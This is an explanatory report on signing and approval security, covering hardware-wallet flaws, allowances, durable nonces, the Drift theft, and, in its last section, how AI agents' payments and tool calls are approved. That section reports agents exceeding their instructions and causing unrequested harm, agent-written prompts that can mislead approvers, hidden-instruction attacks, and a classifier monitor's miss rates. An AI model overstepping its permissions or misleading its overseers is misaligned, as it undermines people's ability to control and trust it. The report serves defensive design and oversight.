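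The flaw dated from August 2025 and was in code that Ledger supplies to the developers of all its apps. Each app had to reject badly timed commands itself, and some didn't do so everywhere. Ledger first added the missing checks to the affected apps, starting with version 1.22.2 of the Ethereum app on 13 August 2026. On 21 August it released a fix for the shared code, which now refuses any new command while an earlier one is waiting for a reply. Users have to update the apps, because new firmware alone doesn't replace them.

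Comparing digests on the screen wouldn't have stopped this attack, since the attacker could replace the data after the comparison. After signing, the signer could have detected the replacement by checking on the second computer whether the signature was valid for the expected digest. That would be too late for an ordinary account, because the attacker could submit the transaction at once, but in a multisig the signer could warn the other owners before they signed.

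#### The dispute over disclosure

Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* reports that the changelog for version 1.22.2 mentioned security issues only in general terms. The security firm TestMachine, which uses an automated scanner, publicly described the flaw between about 21 and 23 August. TestMachine noted that few users had heard about the fix and said it had contacted Ledger's bounty programme. Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, replied that the company had found and fixed the bug itself about two weeks earlier. He accused TestMachine of spreading needless alarm instead of coordinating responsibly.

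OneKey, a rival wallet maker, claimed on 27 August, "We hacked ledger". *OneKey 'hacked' already-patched Ledger app* (Lyon, 2026) reports that OneKey's team had reproduced the attack on the older version 1.22.1. Guillemet replied that reproducing a bug after the fix has shipped isn't hacking.

Ledger released a fix before TestMachine's posts, which supports Ledger's side. But it had written the correction to the shared code on 8 June, more than ten weeks before releasing it, and it published its bulletin only on 27 August. Until TestMachine's posts, most owners had little reason to update quickly. Guillemet also said people with current software were protected. This was true of the timing flaw, but version 1.22.2 still had two other flaws that could defeat the screen's protection. Ledger fixed those in version 1.22.3 on 25 August.

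#### Other failures of the screen

One of these flaws affected transactions that contain a list of operations. The app stored the list's length in a field that could count only to 255, so it recorded a list of 257 operations as having only 1. In a test Ledger describes, the device displayed one harmless operation but signed all 257, and a contract executed them on a private copy of the network, where no real money moved. An attacker would have needed an unusual contract that accepted such a long list and had a suitable descriptor.

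The flaw could be exploited without the user turning on blind signing, since the device appeared to be clear signing normally. Comparing digests would have helped, because the signature, and therefore the digest, covered the whole list. A researcher reported the flaw in March. Ledger merged a fix in May but left it out of version 1.22.2, and the researcher had to point out the omission.

The other flaw affected token swaps. The user accepted the swap in one Ledger app, and the Ethereum app then signed the payment without asking again. Ledger found that the Ethereum app checked the address and the amount but not the function. An approval has the same layout as a transfer, so the app could sign an approval without displaying anything. The damage was limited because only the swap provider could use the approval, and only for the amount the user had agreed to pay.

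According to NIST's *CVE-2026-65058*, three Trezor models prompted the user to confirm only the first part of a contract call's data and then signed all of it, including data at the end that an attacker could change. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity. Trezor has fixed it.

The device itself may not be genuine, either, and nobody can rely on the screen of a device that someone else has altered. Wilkins (2026), in *These Supposedly Super Secure Ledger Blockchain Wallets Are Secretly Draining User's Crypto*, reported in October that Ledger was investigating claims of malicious hardware inside some of its devices.

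Hardware wallets are still much safer than trusting a web page, and attackers could use most of these flaws only after compromising something else. But the flaws are a good reason not to give every owner of a multisig the same model. Ledger acknowledges that several apparently independent confirmations could all have repeated its counting error. Coinlive reports that after the Radiant theft, Safe recommended using devices from different vendors, such as Ledger and Trezor. An attacker would then need a separate flaw in each brand, provided the threshold is too high for the owners using one brand to approve a transaction alone.

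### Checks that need no human attention

Even with good devices, careful comparison is tedious, and people may skip it when they are busy. Software can apply some rules to every transaction, regardless of what the signers noticed, but someone has to write and maintain each rule.

#### Allow-lists

An allow-list limits a wallet to known destinations, but it has to check the exact data that the owners sign. WazirX's list apparently didn't stop a malicious transaction. Inc42 reports that the transaction went to none of the listed addresses, and that WazirX expected Liminal's policy to block it. Liminal says the fields it used for policy checks contained legitimate details, which suggests that the policy checked different data from what the owners signed. A list enforced by the multisig's own contract wouldn't have this gap.

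For token payments, the rule also has to find the recipient inside the calldata. It must also check which function is being called, or it will accept an approval in place of a payment, as Ledger's swap check did.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Staff have to add each new recipient to the list of approved addresses in advance, and in an emergency they may be unable to move funds to a safe new address. The company must also trust whoever can edit the list, because an attacker's first step may be a harmless-looking request to add an address.

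#### Guards

The owners of a Safe multisig wallet can install a guard, a separate contract that the wallet calls to check each transaction before and after it runs. If either check fails, the transaction fails. A guard can enforce a ban on delegatecall, which would have stopped both the Bybit and WazirX transactions.

The owners can make exceptions for a few known contracts, such as the one Safe uses for batches, but each exception needs careful review. They also have to decide whether and how the guard can be removed. If an ordinary transaction can remove it, an attacker with a forged page can trick the signers into removing it and then into approving the delegatecall. Having to deceive them twice makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. If nothing can remove the guard, a bug in it could block every payment and lock up the funds permanently.

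Each transaction also costs a little more in network fees. The multisig's owners now have to trust the guard's developer and anyone who can change its settings. A guard doesn't cover modules, which are add-on contracts that can move a multisig's assets without new signatures from its owners.

#### Co-signing services

A co-signing service holds one of the multisig's keys and signs only when a request satisfies a policy, such as a daily limit or a list of recipients. Unlike a simple guard, it can use information from outside the blockchain, such as the customer's payment records. It could rebuild the transaction from those records and compare its digest with the one it was asked to sign, so that nobody has to check 64 characters by eye.

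Liminal, the co-signer at WazirX, didn't provide this kind of independent check. It says it adds the final signature once enough of the client's staff have validly signed, and that it signed the malicious transaction because three employees had. A co-signer that treats the other signatures as evidence that a request is safe will also sign a malicious request that the others signed by mistake.

The client pays for the service and waits for its answer, and an outage can stop payments. The client also has to trust the service's software, staff and key storage. How much protection it gets depends on the signature threshold. WazirX's multisig needed four of six signatures, and WazirX held five of the keys, so four of its own signers could have bypassed Liminal. The attacker had collected only three signatures from WazirX, so he also needed Liminal's. If the contract always requires the co-signer's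 signature, deceived staff can't bypass it, but the client can't reach its own money if the service shuts down.

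## Limiting what a signature can do later

The checks described so far happen before or during signing. But some signatures stay powerful long afterwards, while balances grow and contracts change, so a person can understand a request perfectly and still lose money to it a year later. Here are four such signatures:

| What the person signs | What it allows | When it ends | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
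| Token allowance | One address can move up to a set amount of one token | When the spender has used it up | Set the allowance to zero in a new transaction |
| Permit | Anyone can submit it to create an allowance | The deadline ends the right to submit it, but not the resulting allowance | Use up its nonce before submission, or set the allowance to zero afterwards |
| EIP-7702 authorisation | A contract's code can act for the whole account | Never | Sign a new authorisation for the zero address |
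| Solana transaction with a durable nonce | The instructions in the transaction can run once | Never | Whoever controls the nonce replaces it |

### Token allowances

An ERC-20 allowance has no expiry date. Disconnecting a wallet from a website doesn't cancel it, because the allowance is stored in the token's contract. To cancel it, the owner has to send another `approve` transaction with an amount of zero and pay the network fee.

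An owner who lowers an allowance from 100 tokens to 50 can lose 150, because the spender can take the 100 just before the change and the 50 just after. It is safer to set the allowance to zero and check that the spender has taken no tokens before setting the new amount. USDT's contract rejects a direct change from one non-zero amount to another.

Suppose someone has 2,000 tokens worth a dollar each and spends 100 of them at a marketplace. Six months later they have 5,000 tokens, and an attacker takes over the marketplace's contract, perhaps by replacing the code behind its proxy.

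| | Exact allowance | Unlimited allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at risk between approval and purchase | 100 | 2,000 |
| Allowance left after the purchase | 0 | Effectively unlimited |
| Loss when the attacker takes over | 0 | 5,000 |
| Extra loss if 3,000 more tokens arrive before the owner revokes | 0 | 3,000 |
| New approvals needed for nine more purchases | 9 | 0 |

If each approval costs 30 cents, the exact allowances add $2.70 in fees over the nine later purchases. With $5,000 at stake, that is worth paying if the chance of a compromise is more than about 1 in 1,850. However, the nine extra prompts could also teach the buyer to click without reading.

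The buyer also can't rely on the wallet to point out the difference, since Hu and colleagues found that many extensions miss dangerous approvals.

Permit2, the shared contract for managing token allowances, can give each one an expiry date. But the owner must first grant Permit2 itself an allowance over the token, and applications commonly ask for an unlimited one.

### Permits with distant deadlines

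The allowance that a permit creates can outlast the permit's deadline. If a permit for an unlimited amount has a ten-minute deadline and the spender submits it after five minutes, the allowance lasts until the owner revokes it. A safe permit therefore needs a small amount as well as a short deadline.

To cancel a permit, the owner must first compare its nonce with the token's counter to see whether anyone has submitted it. If the two match, submitting a zero-value permit with the same nonce will cancel it. If the counter has advanced, the permit may already have created an allowance, so the owner should check the spender's allowance and set it to zero.

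### EIP-7702 authorisations

Under EIP-7702, an account's owner can let the account run a contract's code by signing an authorisation that contains a chain number, the contract's address and the account's transaction counter. Anyone can submit the signed authorisation. From then on, a call to the account runs the contract's code with control over the account's ether, tokens and storage. The private key still works as before.

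This authorisation is much broader than an allowance, which covers one token. It also identifies the code only by its address, so if that address belongs to a proxy, the proxy's owner can later change what the account does.

An unsubmitted authorisation stops working on a network once the account's counter there passes the signed value, so sending an ordinary transaction from the account can cancel it. An authorisation signed with a chain number of zero is valid on every network that supports the feature. Someone could therefore keep an authorisation that was used or cancelled on one network and submit it on another if the account's counter there reaches the signed value.

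To remove the code, the owner signs an authorisation for the zero address. Malicious code may take any ether sent to the account for the fee, but another account can submit the authorisation and pay the fee instead. The owner must also revoke any allowances that the code granted while it had control. These steps are not enough if a thief has the private key, because the thief can sign a new authorisation.

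Wallets can reduce the risk by signing authorisations only for contracts that the wallet's developers have reviewed, but users then can't choose other code, even when it is safe.

### Durable nonces and Solana's one-minute limit

An ordinary Solana transaction includes the hash of a recent block. According to Solana's *Deferred Execution*, the network rejects the transaction once that hash is about 150 blocks old, which takes 60 to 90 seconds. The window is likely to shrink, since Helius' *Agave 4.2* (2026) lists a plan to cut the time per block slot from 400 to 350 milliseconds. At that speed, 150 slots take about 53 seconds.

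Solana's developers introduced the limit to prevent replay attacks. Eiderman explains in *Drift Protocol Hack using Solana Durable Nonces* that the network only needs to check recent transactions for duplicates, because older ones are invalid. Eiderman is chief technology officer of Utila, which sells wallet software to companies.

The limit also protects people who have signed something by mistake, since an attacker has only about a minute to use the signature. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025), published the day after the Bybit theft, describes how a group could use the limit to sign safely even if its members can't see what they are signing. The first person signs and submits a transaction, waits two minutes, and checks the ledger for anything unexpected. If nothing else has appeared, any other transaction that person was tricked into signing has expired, and the next person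 can begin.

A signed Ethereum transaction has no expiry time. It stays valid until the account uses the same counter value for another transaction. Swende (2019) proposed an expiry time in *EIP-1681*, but the proposal has stalled.

A short signing window is inconvenient for companies. Fireblocks' *Extending the Solana signing window for institutional transactions* points out that an approval group may have three or more people in different time zones, and the network rejects their transaction if they don't all sign within about a minute.

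Durable nonces solve this by replacing the block's hash with a value stored in a special account on the ledger. The transaction's first instruction changes the stored value, so the transaction can run only once. Until then, it stays valid, and anyone who has a copy can submit it. Solana's *Durable Nonces*, a lesson for developers, recommended the feature for multisig wallets.

Each nonce account has an authority, a key that can cancel the waiting transaction by replacing the stored value. If the signer doesn't hold that key, they can't cancel the transaction. Eiderman also notes that anyone can create a nonce account and assign it to someone else's key.

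OtterSec's procedure starts by searching the ledger for nonce accounts assigned to each signer. This check is useful, but it would miss a nonce account whose authority is the attacker. The attacker can add their own signature for the nonce to a transaction that the victim also signs.

### The Drift theft

Drift was a large exchange on Solana where people traded, lent and borrowed. A five-person Security Council controlled its settings through a multisig built with Squads software. Any two members could change the exchange's administrator, and the change took effect immediately.

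#### Preparation

*Drift Protocol’s $285 Million Heist Started With a Handshake* (Okoth, 2026) summarises Drift's account of how the attackers got close to its staff. They posed as traders for six months, met contributors at several conferences and deposited $1 million of their own money. They also used a known flaw in the code editor VSCode and a fake wallet app that they distributed through TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps.

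On 11 March 2026 the attackers withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and used it to fund a new token named CVT. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) describes how they traded CVT with themselves until it had a price history near $1. Four Pillars, a research firm, estimates that the token's trading pool held only about $500.

Four durable nonce accounts appeared on 23 March. According to Drift's timeline, two were linked to Security Council members and the attackers controlled the other two. BlockSec takes this as a sign that two of the five members had already signed transactions. The accounts alone don't prove it, because the attackers could have created them without the members' help.

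On 27 March, Drift made a planned move to a new multisig configuration because a council member had changed. The move made any signatures collected under the old configuration useless. By 30 March, a new nonce account was linked to a member of the new multisig, and BlockSec concludes that the attackers had again obtained two approvals. Eiderman dates the creation of the victims' nonce accounts to the day before the theft, which conflicts with Drift's timeline.

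#### Takeover and withdrawals

On 1 April, Drift made a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, at 16:05 UTC, the attackers submitted two transactions that council members had signed in advance:

1. The first created a proposal to change Drift's administrator and approved it for one member.
2. The second, four slots later, approved the proposal for another member and executed it.

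Four slots usually take about 1.6 seconds. Without durable nonces, the attackers would have needed to deceive both members within about a minute of each other, or submit one approval early and risk someone noticing it.

The new administrator then dismantled Drift's protections in one transaction. According to Four Pillars, the administrator listed CVT as collateral, assigned it a price feed the attackers controlled, and gave it the maximum weight in calculating how much a customer could borrow. The administrator also raised the withdrawal limits on major assets to about 500 trillion.

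The attackers deposited CVT that was now supposedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars and borrowed real assets against it. They made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Drift's code worked as designed, but its settings contained false values.

Drift posted its first public warning around 18:10. It paused the exchange at 18:31:47 (Drift, 2026), almost two and a half hours after the takeover. BlockSec used the attackers' withdrawal account to calculate a loss of $285.3 million, and Drift later put the total at $295.4 million. More than half of that was in JLP, a token that represents a share of another exchange's trading pool.

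In April, Drift blamed UNC4736, the North Korean group that Mandiant had linked to the Radiant theft, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). Drift (2026) later reported that Mandiant had conclusively attributed the Drift theft to a different North Korean group, UNC6862.

#### What the signers saw

In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), Drift called the theft "a novel attack involving durable nonces". Drift also referred to "transaction misrepresentation", which implies that the requests looked like something else but doesn't explain what the signers saw.

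BlockSec attributes the approvals to phishing or misleading requests. Four Pillars thinks the signers most likely believed they were approving routine operations. Eiderman calls the theft "just a 'blind signing' attack" like the one on Bybit, and assumes that the signers' wallets didn't highlight the durable nonces.

These inferences are plausible, but neither BlockSec nor Eiderman cites a record of what was on the signers' screens. The missing record matters because the remedy depends on what the signers saw, if anything. A wallet that clearly described the change of administrator could have helped someone who was looking at unreadable data. It would have helped much less if malware had falsified the description, or had used a key stored on an infected computer without a signer's approval.

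Drift said it would require dedicated signing devices for its relaunch and have signers verify each transaction outside the main signing interface. It also planned to disable durable nonces for all signers.

### Controls and their costs

#### Short deadlines

When a service will submit a permit right away, a deadline of half an hour is usually plenty. If the network is busy and the permit expires, the user only has to sign another one. Replacing an expired permit is harder for a company whose staff have to coordinate their signatures.

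Utila's software partly solves this problem by collecting every approval first and adding the recent block's hash just before signing. Reviewers can take their time, and the signature still expires in about a minute. Eiderman acknowledges that this doesn't work when an application prevents the wallet from changing the hash.

Solana may remove durable nonces. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports on a November 2026 draft proposal that would require every transaction to use a recent block's hash. The proposal's stated purpose is to simplify the network's software, and it links the special rules for nonces to past security flaws. Custodians and exchanges would have to change how they work. The proposal suggests that separate programs could support delayed signing, but these would need their own expiry and cancellation rules to avoid recreating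 the danger.

#### Regular revocation

Someone who reviews their allowances every month can revoke those they no longer need. Each revocation costs a fee, and a thief can still act between reviews. Revoking an allowance for a service used every week achieves little if the owner immediately grants another unlimited one. Revoking an old allowance for a forgotten service is more useful, because it removes a risk and the owner loses nothing.

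#### More approvals

Requiring three approvals instead of two would have made the attack on Drift harder. If an attacker has a one in five chance of deceiving each of five signers independently, they get at least two approvals 26% of the time and at least three 6% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the signers share a source of information. But a higher threshold also makes it harder for the signers to act when some of them are travelling or have lost their keys.

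#### Cancelling signatures when signers change

A departing signer may have approved transactions that nobody else remembers. When a multisig's signers change, the group should therefore cancel every unused signature, either by moving to a new multisig or by replacing the counters and nonces the signatures depend on. This also cancels legitimate transactions signed in advance, such as an emergency withdrawal.

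Drift's change of signers worked in this respect, but the attackers obtained new approvals within days. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped the attackers, because people expect unfamiliar administrative requests when signers change. A group could reduce this risk by postponing all other administrative changes until the new arrangement is settled and a second person has checked each request.

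### When a delay helps

A timelock is a mandatory delay between approving an action and executing it. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for changes to a protocol's core settings, and Crowell & Moring, a law firm, suggests 24 to 72 hours for major financial or administrative actions. With a 48-hour timelock, Drift's new administrator couldn't have taken over before 3 April, and the pending change would have been visible on the ledger in the meantime.

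Drift would then have had a good chance of stopping the theft, but only if someone was watching. The withdrawals probably raised the alarm on 1 April, and a pending change of administrator wouldn't have done so in the same way because it doesn't move any money. The nonce accounts had been public since 23 March, but they hadn't led anyone to stop the attack. The timelock therefore needs an alert that reaches someone who can recognise a bad change and cancel it. After a cancellation, the attackers also couldn't have reused their stored approvals, since each durable nonce works only once.

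A delay is much less useful in these situations:

- The reviewers rely on the same forged page or unreadable data as the signers.
- Only the people whom the attacker has deceived can cancel the action.
- The attacker can remove the timelock first. Any change to the timelock should have to wait as well.
- The waiting happens before the action is public. Drift's attackers could hold their signatures for days, and the other signers had no pending proposal to inspect.
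- The thief already has the necessary permission. Someone with an unlimited allowance can take the tokens immediately.

The main drawback is that honest administrators have to wait too, even to fix a bug that is draining customers' money. A common compromise lets a small group pause the service immediately but still delays changes to its code or to who controls it. But an attacker who deceives that group into pausing the service can lock customers out.

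A delay on outgoing transfers can save some of the money after a theft. Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, held two of the Drift attackers' transfers until late July. At the prices Drift used for its losses, the two transfers were worth about $5.3 million, less than 2% of the total loss. The attackers had moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Drift could trace about 130,259 ether to four wallets but couldn't freeze it.

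## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web, running commands or buying something. When an agent prepares a payment, it builds a request that someone else has to approve, as a website did in the wallet cases. Designers have to decide which payments need a person's approval, what that person sees, and which limits apply to payments that nobody reviews.

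### Payments that an agent proposes

In July 2026 Ledger released a set of tools called Ledger Agent Stack. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), an agent using them can read balances and draft transactions by itself, but sensitive actions need confirmation on a Ledger device. Ledger's developer documentation, which warns that the tools are at an early stage, describes how this works for an agent running on a remote server:

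1. The owner registers the agent with their device.
2. The agent adds an "intent", a structured request for one action, to the owner's queue.
3. The owner reviews the request later, through clear signing on the device.
4. The owner approves or rejects it there. The agent never has access to the private key.

In one of Ledger's examples, the owner asks for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon under $300. The agent finds it and drafts a card payment, and the owner confirms the exact charge. In another, the agent swaps $200 of USDC for bitcoin every Friday. The owner would have to give 52 nearly identical approvals a year, and Bybit's signers were deceived during a similarly routine transfer.

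Ledger says that a compromised agent can ask for a signature but can't make one. This is an advantage over giving the agent a key, but it relies on the owner reading the screen and on the device having a description of the transaction to show.

*Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), an essay by Ledger executive Ian Rogers, proposes asking the owner for approval less often. The owner sets a policy on secure hardware, based on conditions such as the amount, recipient, asset and time of day. Payments within the policy go ahead automatically, and the rest need a person's approval. Rogers argues that the language model shouldn't enforce the policy, because it is useful precisely for finding paths that a predictable program wouldn't. He also wants people to approve payments on a separate device, away from any malware on their phone or laptop. Ledger sells such devices, but the Radiant theft supports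 his point.

A hackathon prototype, *Agent Payments with Ledger* (2026), which isn't an official Ledger product, applies the same idea to small payments. As skills.cat describes it, the owner signs a spending policy once, for example 5 USDC a day for paid online services. The agent can then spend up to that amount without asking, which comes to at most 1,825 USDC in a year, and the owner can revoke the policy at any time.

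Some companies leave it to users to limit what an agent can do. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a kit that lets agents transact on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user defines. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) reports that Binance's service has no built-in loss limit. Users can restrict an agent to a subaccount with its own limits, but someone who skips that step may risk much more than they realise.

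### Signed mandates for ordinary purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency. Its current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026. According to its introduction, payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which raises the question of how a merchant can know that the user authorised a particular purchase when an agent makes it.

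A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised an AI agent to do. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.

If the user is present, a card purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent assembles the order, and the merchant returns a signed copy of the checkout.
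2. The agent passes the checkout and the payment details to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user.
3. The user approves, and the surface returns signed mandates that contain a hash of the merchant's checkout.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant checks that the hash matches the checkout it created, and takes the payment.

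This serves the same purpose as comparing digests on a hardware wallet, but the merchant's software makes the comparison, so nobody has to read 64 characters. AP2 also requires the trusted surface to run on deterministic code, without a language model.

If the user is going to be away, they approve constraints in advance, such as a maximum price. The resulting "open" mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. The agent later signs the exact purchase with its private key, and the merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the constraints.

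A purchase can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong, for example if the agent buys shoes under the maximum price but in the wrong size. The design also relies on the shopping agent not to use one approval for several purchases. The agent must not present a second open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, but the specification itself treats the agent as a potential attacker. To stop a compromised agent from breaking this rule, merchants or payment companies would have to keep track of used mandates, as a token's contract does with the nonce in a permit.

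Second, one company may fill several of the protocol's roles, including the shopping agent and the trusted surface. An attacker who took over that company's systems could falsify both the request and its description, as the altered script on Safe's website did.

These arrangements divide the work as follows:

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger's approval queue | Each request, on the device | No signature without confirmation on the device |
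| Ledger's proposed policies | Only requests outside the policy | Limits on amount, recipient, asset and time |
| AP2, user present | The finished purchase | The purchase matches the merchant's signed checkout |
| AP2, user absent | The constraints, in advance | The purchase meets the constraints, and the mandate hasn't expired |
| Binance's Agent OS | Whatever limits they set up | The subaccount's limits, if there are any |

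### Commands and tool calls

Most requests from agents don't involve money. A coding agent may need to edit a file, run a shell command or fetch a web page. Each of these is a tool call, a structured instruction from the model that other software carries out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which shows they were willing to object to some things, though many of those objections were probably about how to do the work rather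 than about safety.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment is a more realistic test of how people respond to rare harmful requests than most wallet studies, which used sessions where such requests were common.

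The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall over time, because people who click quickly also see more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting a mode that interrupts users less. Even with those reservations, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

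#### Designs that ask less often

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, became the default for individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because the user can review and undo those edits. A classifier, which is itself a language model, allows or blocks all other actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

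The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic and the safety company Apollo Research then tested it on artificial attacks designed to get past it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements.

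Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models with no permission checks, so in this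 test the models themselves provided nearly all the protection.

Even before auto mode, many users had stopped approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent, which helps only if they can stop it before it does something irreversible.

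### A $4,800 invoice

Suppose a company's agent asks a manager to approve a payment of $4,800 to a printing firm. The manager could see either of these prompts:

| | Written by the agent | Drawn by separate payment software |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Invoice 2231 from Harbour Printing matches our order. Shall I pay it?" | Pay $4,800.00 to Harbour Printing Ltd |
| Account | Not shown | 4471 0098 2635, never used before |
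| Predicted effect | Not shown | Company's balance falls from $31,250 to $26,450 |
| Limit at execution | None | One payment of $4,800 to this account, before 5 p.m. today |

Suppose a fraudster has intercepted the invoice and replaced the account number, and the agent has copied the new number without detecting the change. Everything in the agent's message is true, but a manager who approves it will lose the money. The second prompt shows that the company has never paid this account. The manager can then phone the printing firm, using a number from the company's own records.

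The payment software reads the payee, account and amount from the order it will send to the bank. It checks the account against past payments without input from the agent. It can't verify whether the company owes the money, and the account would match a past payment if the fraudster had already used it for an earlier invoice. The second prompt is still much safer, and the wallet cases help explain why.

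#### Bind the approval to the exact action

Unlike a signature, a click on "Approve" is tied to particular data only if the software links them. The payment service should therefore store the payee, account, amount and deadline that the manager saw, and reject a payment that differs in any of them.

It also has to lock these values before it displays them. Ledger's timing flaw let a computer change a transaction while the owner was still reading it. Ripple's *Intents and approvals* describes custody software in which nobody can alter a request after submission. The agent would have to submit a new request, which would need its own approval.

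Approval in ordinary language is much less precise. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. "Pay the printer" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify an account or amount.

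#### Don't let the requester write the only description

A manager who relies on an agent's report of its own payment is in the same position as Bybit's signers, who relied on the page that produced the request. Agents' approval prompts can be made to mislead the people who read them.

Anthropic applied this principle to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, since these might mislead it into approving a dangerous action. The classifier also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic added both kinds of text in a test, the classifier did worse at judging real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

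The manager should probably still see the agent's summary, because an account number doesn't show what the payment is for. The software can display the summary below the payment details and label it as written by the agent. Plain language also helps, as Qin and Duan's experiment suggests, provided it is accurate.

#### Expect things to change after the preview

While the agent's request is waiting, a colleague might pay the invoice by hand or the printing firm might cancel it, just as another trade can go through between a swap's simulation and its execution. The payment software should repeat its checks just before it sends the money, and stop if the invoice is no longer open.

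Existing systems do parts of this. Ripple's *Manage intents and approvals* describes software that can test a request before anyone signs it, reporting likely errors and estimates. Privy, which provides wallets to developers, cancels proposed transfers after 72 hours by default. According to its documentation, it also dismisses all of a wallet's pending requests when someone updates the wallet, so an old approval can't take effect under new settings. Claude Code's classifier receives the current state of the project before it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work.

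These checks narrow the gap between the preview and the action but do not close it. A limit enforced by the bank or payment service is stronger because it applies when the payment is made, just as a minimum output applies when a swap executes.

#### Treat "always allow" as an allowance

A manager who is tired of approval prompts might tell the software to always allow payments of up to $5,000. This rule doesn't limit the total, so a faulty agent could spend $100,000 by making 20 payments within minutes. A safer rule would allow up to $5,000 a month to a printing firm's confirmed account until the end of the year. As with a token allowance, the rule needs a recipient, a total and an expiry date, and the manager needs an easy way to revoke it.

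Users of coding agents often grant much broader permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run with any instructions, which it considers practically equivalent. (It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

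A Python script can delete files or send data to a stranger, so a rule that allows Python is less restrictive than it looks. A user can infer little about a command's effect from the program's name, just as they can infer little about a transaction's effect from the name of the contract function it calls. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends these broad rules so that the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

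#### Keep the approvers' information separate

Requiring a second manager to approve the invoice adds little if both managers read the agent's summary. It would help more if one of them got the account number directly from the supplier or from records that the agent can't edit.

The Claude Code experiment shows how little a second reviewer can add. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the testers and the classifier probably had trouble with some of the same commands. Blocking a command whenever either reviewer objected would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

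### The Binance theft

The attackers in the largest cryptocurrency theft so far used an AI tool, but apparently did not deceive an approver. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a Binance engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs the exchange's transactions. They took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets within four minutes before moving on to bitcoin and other assets.

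Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes Binance as saying that the attackers used "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", without explaining the method. Neither article describes a person approving a false request. If nobody saw a prompt, a clearer prompt couldn't have stopped the first transfers. A limit on how much the signing service would release might have stopped them if it had been enforced outside the systems that the attackers controlled.

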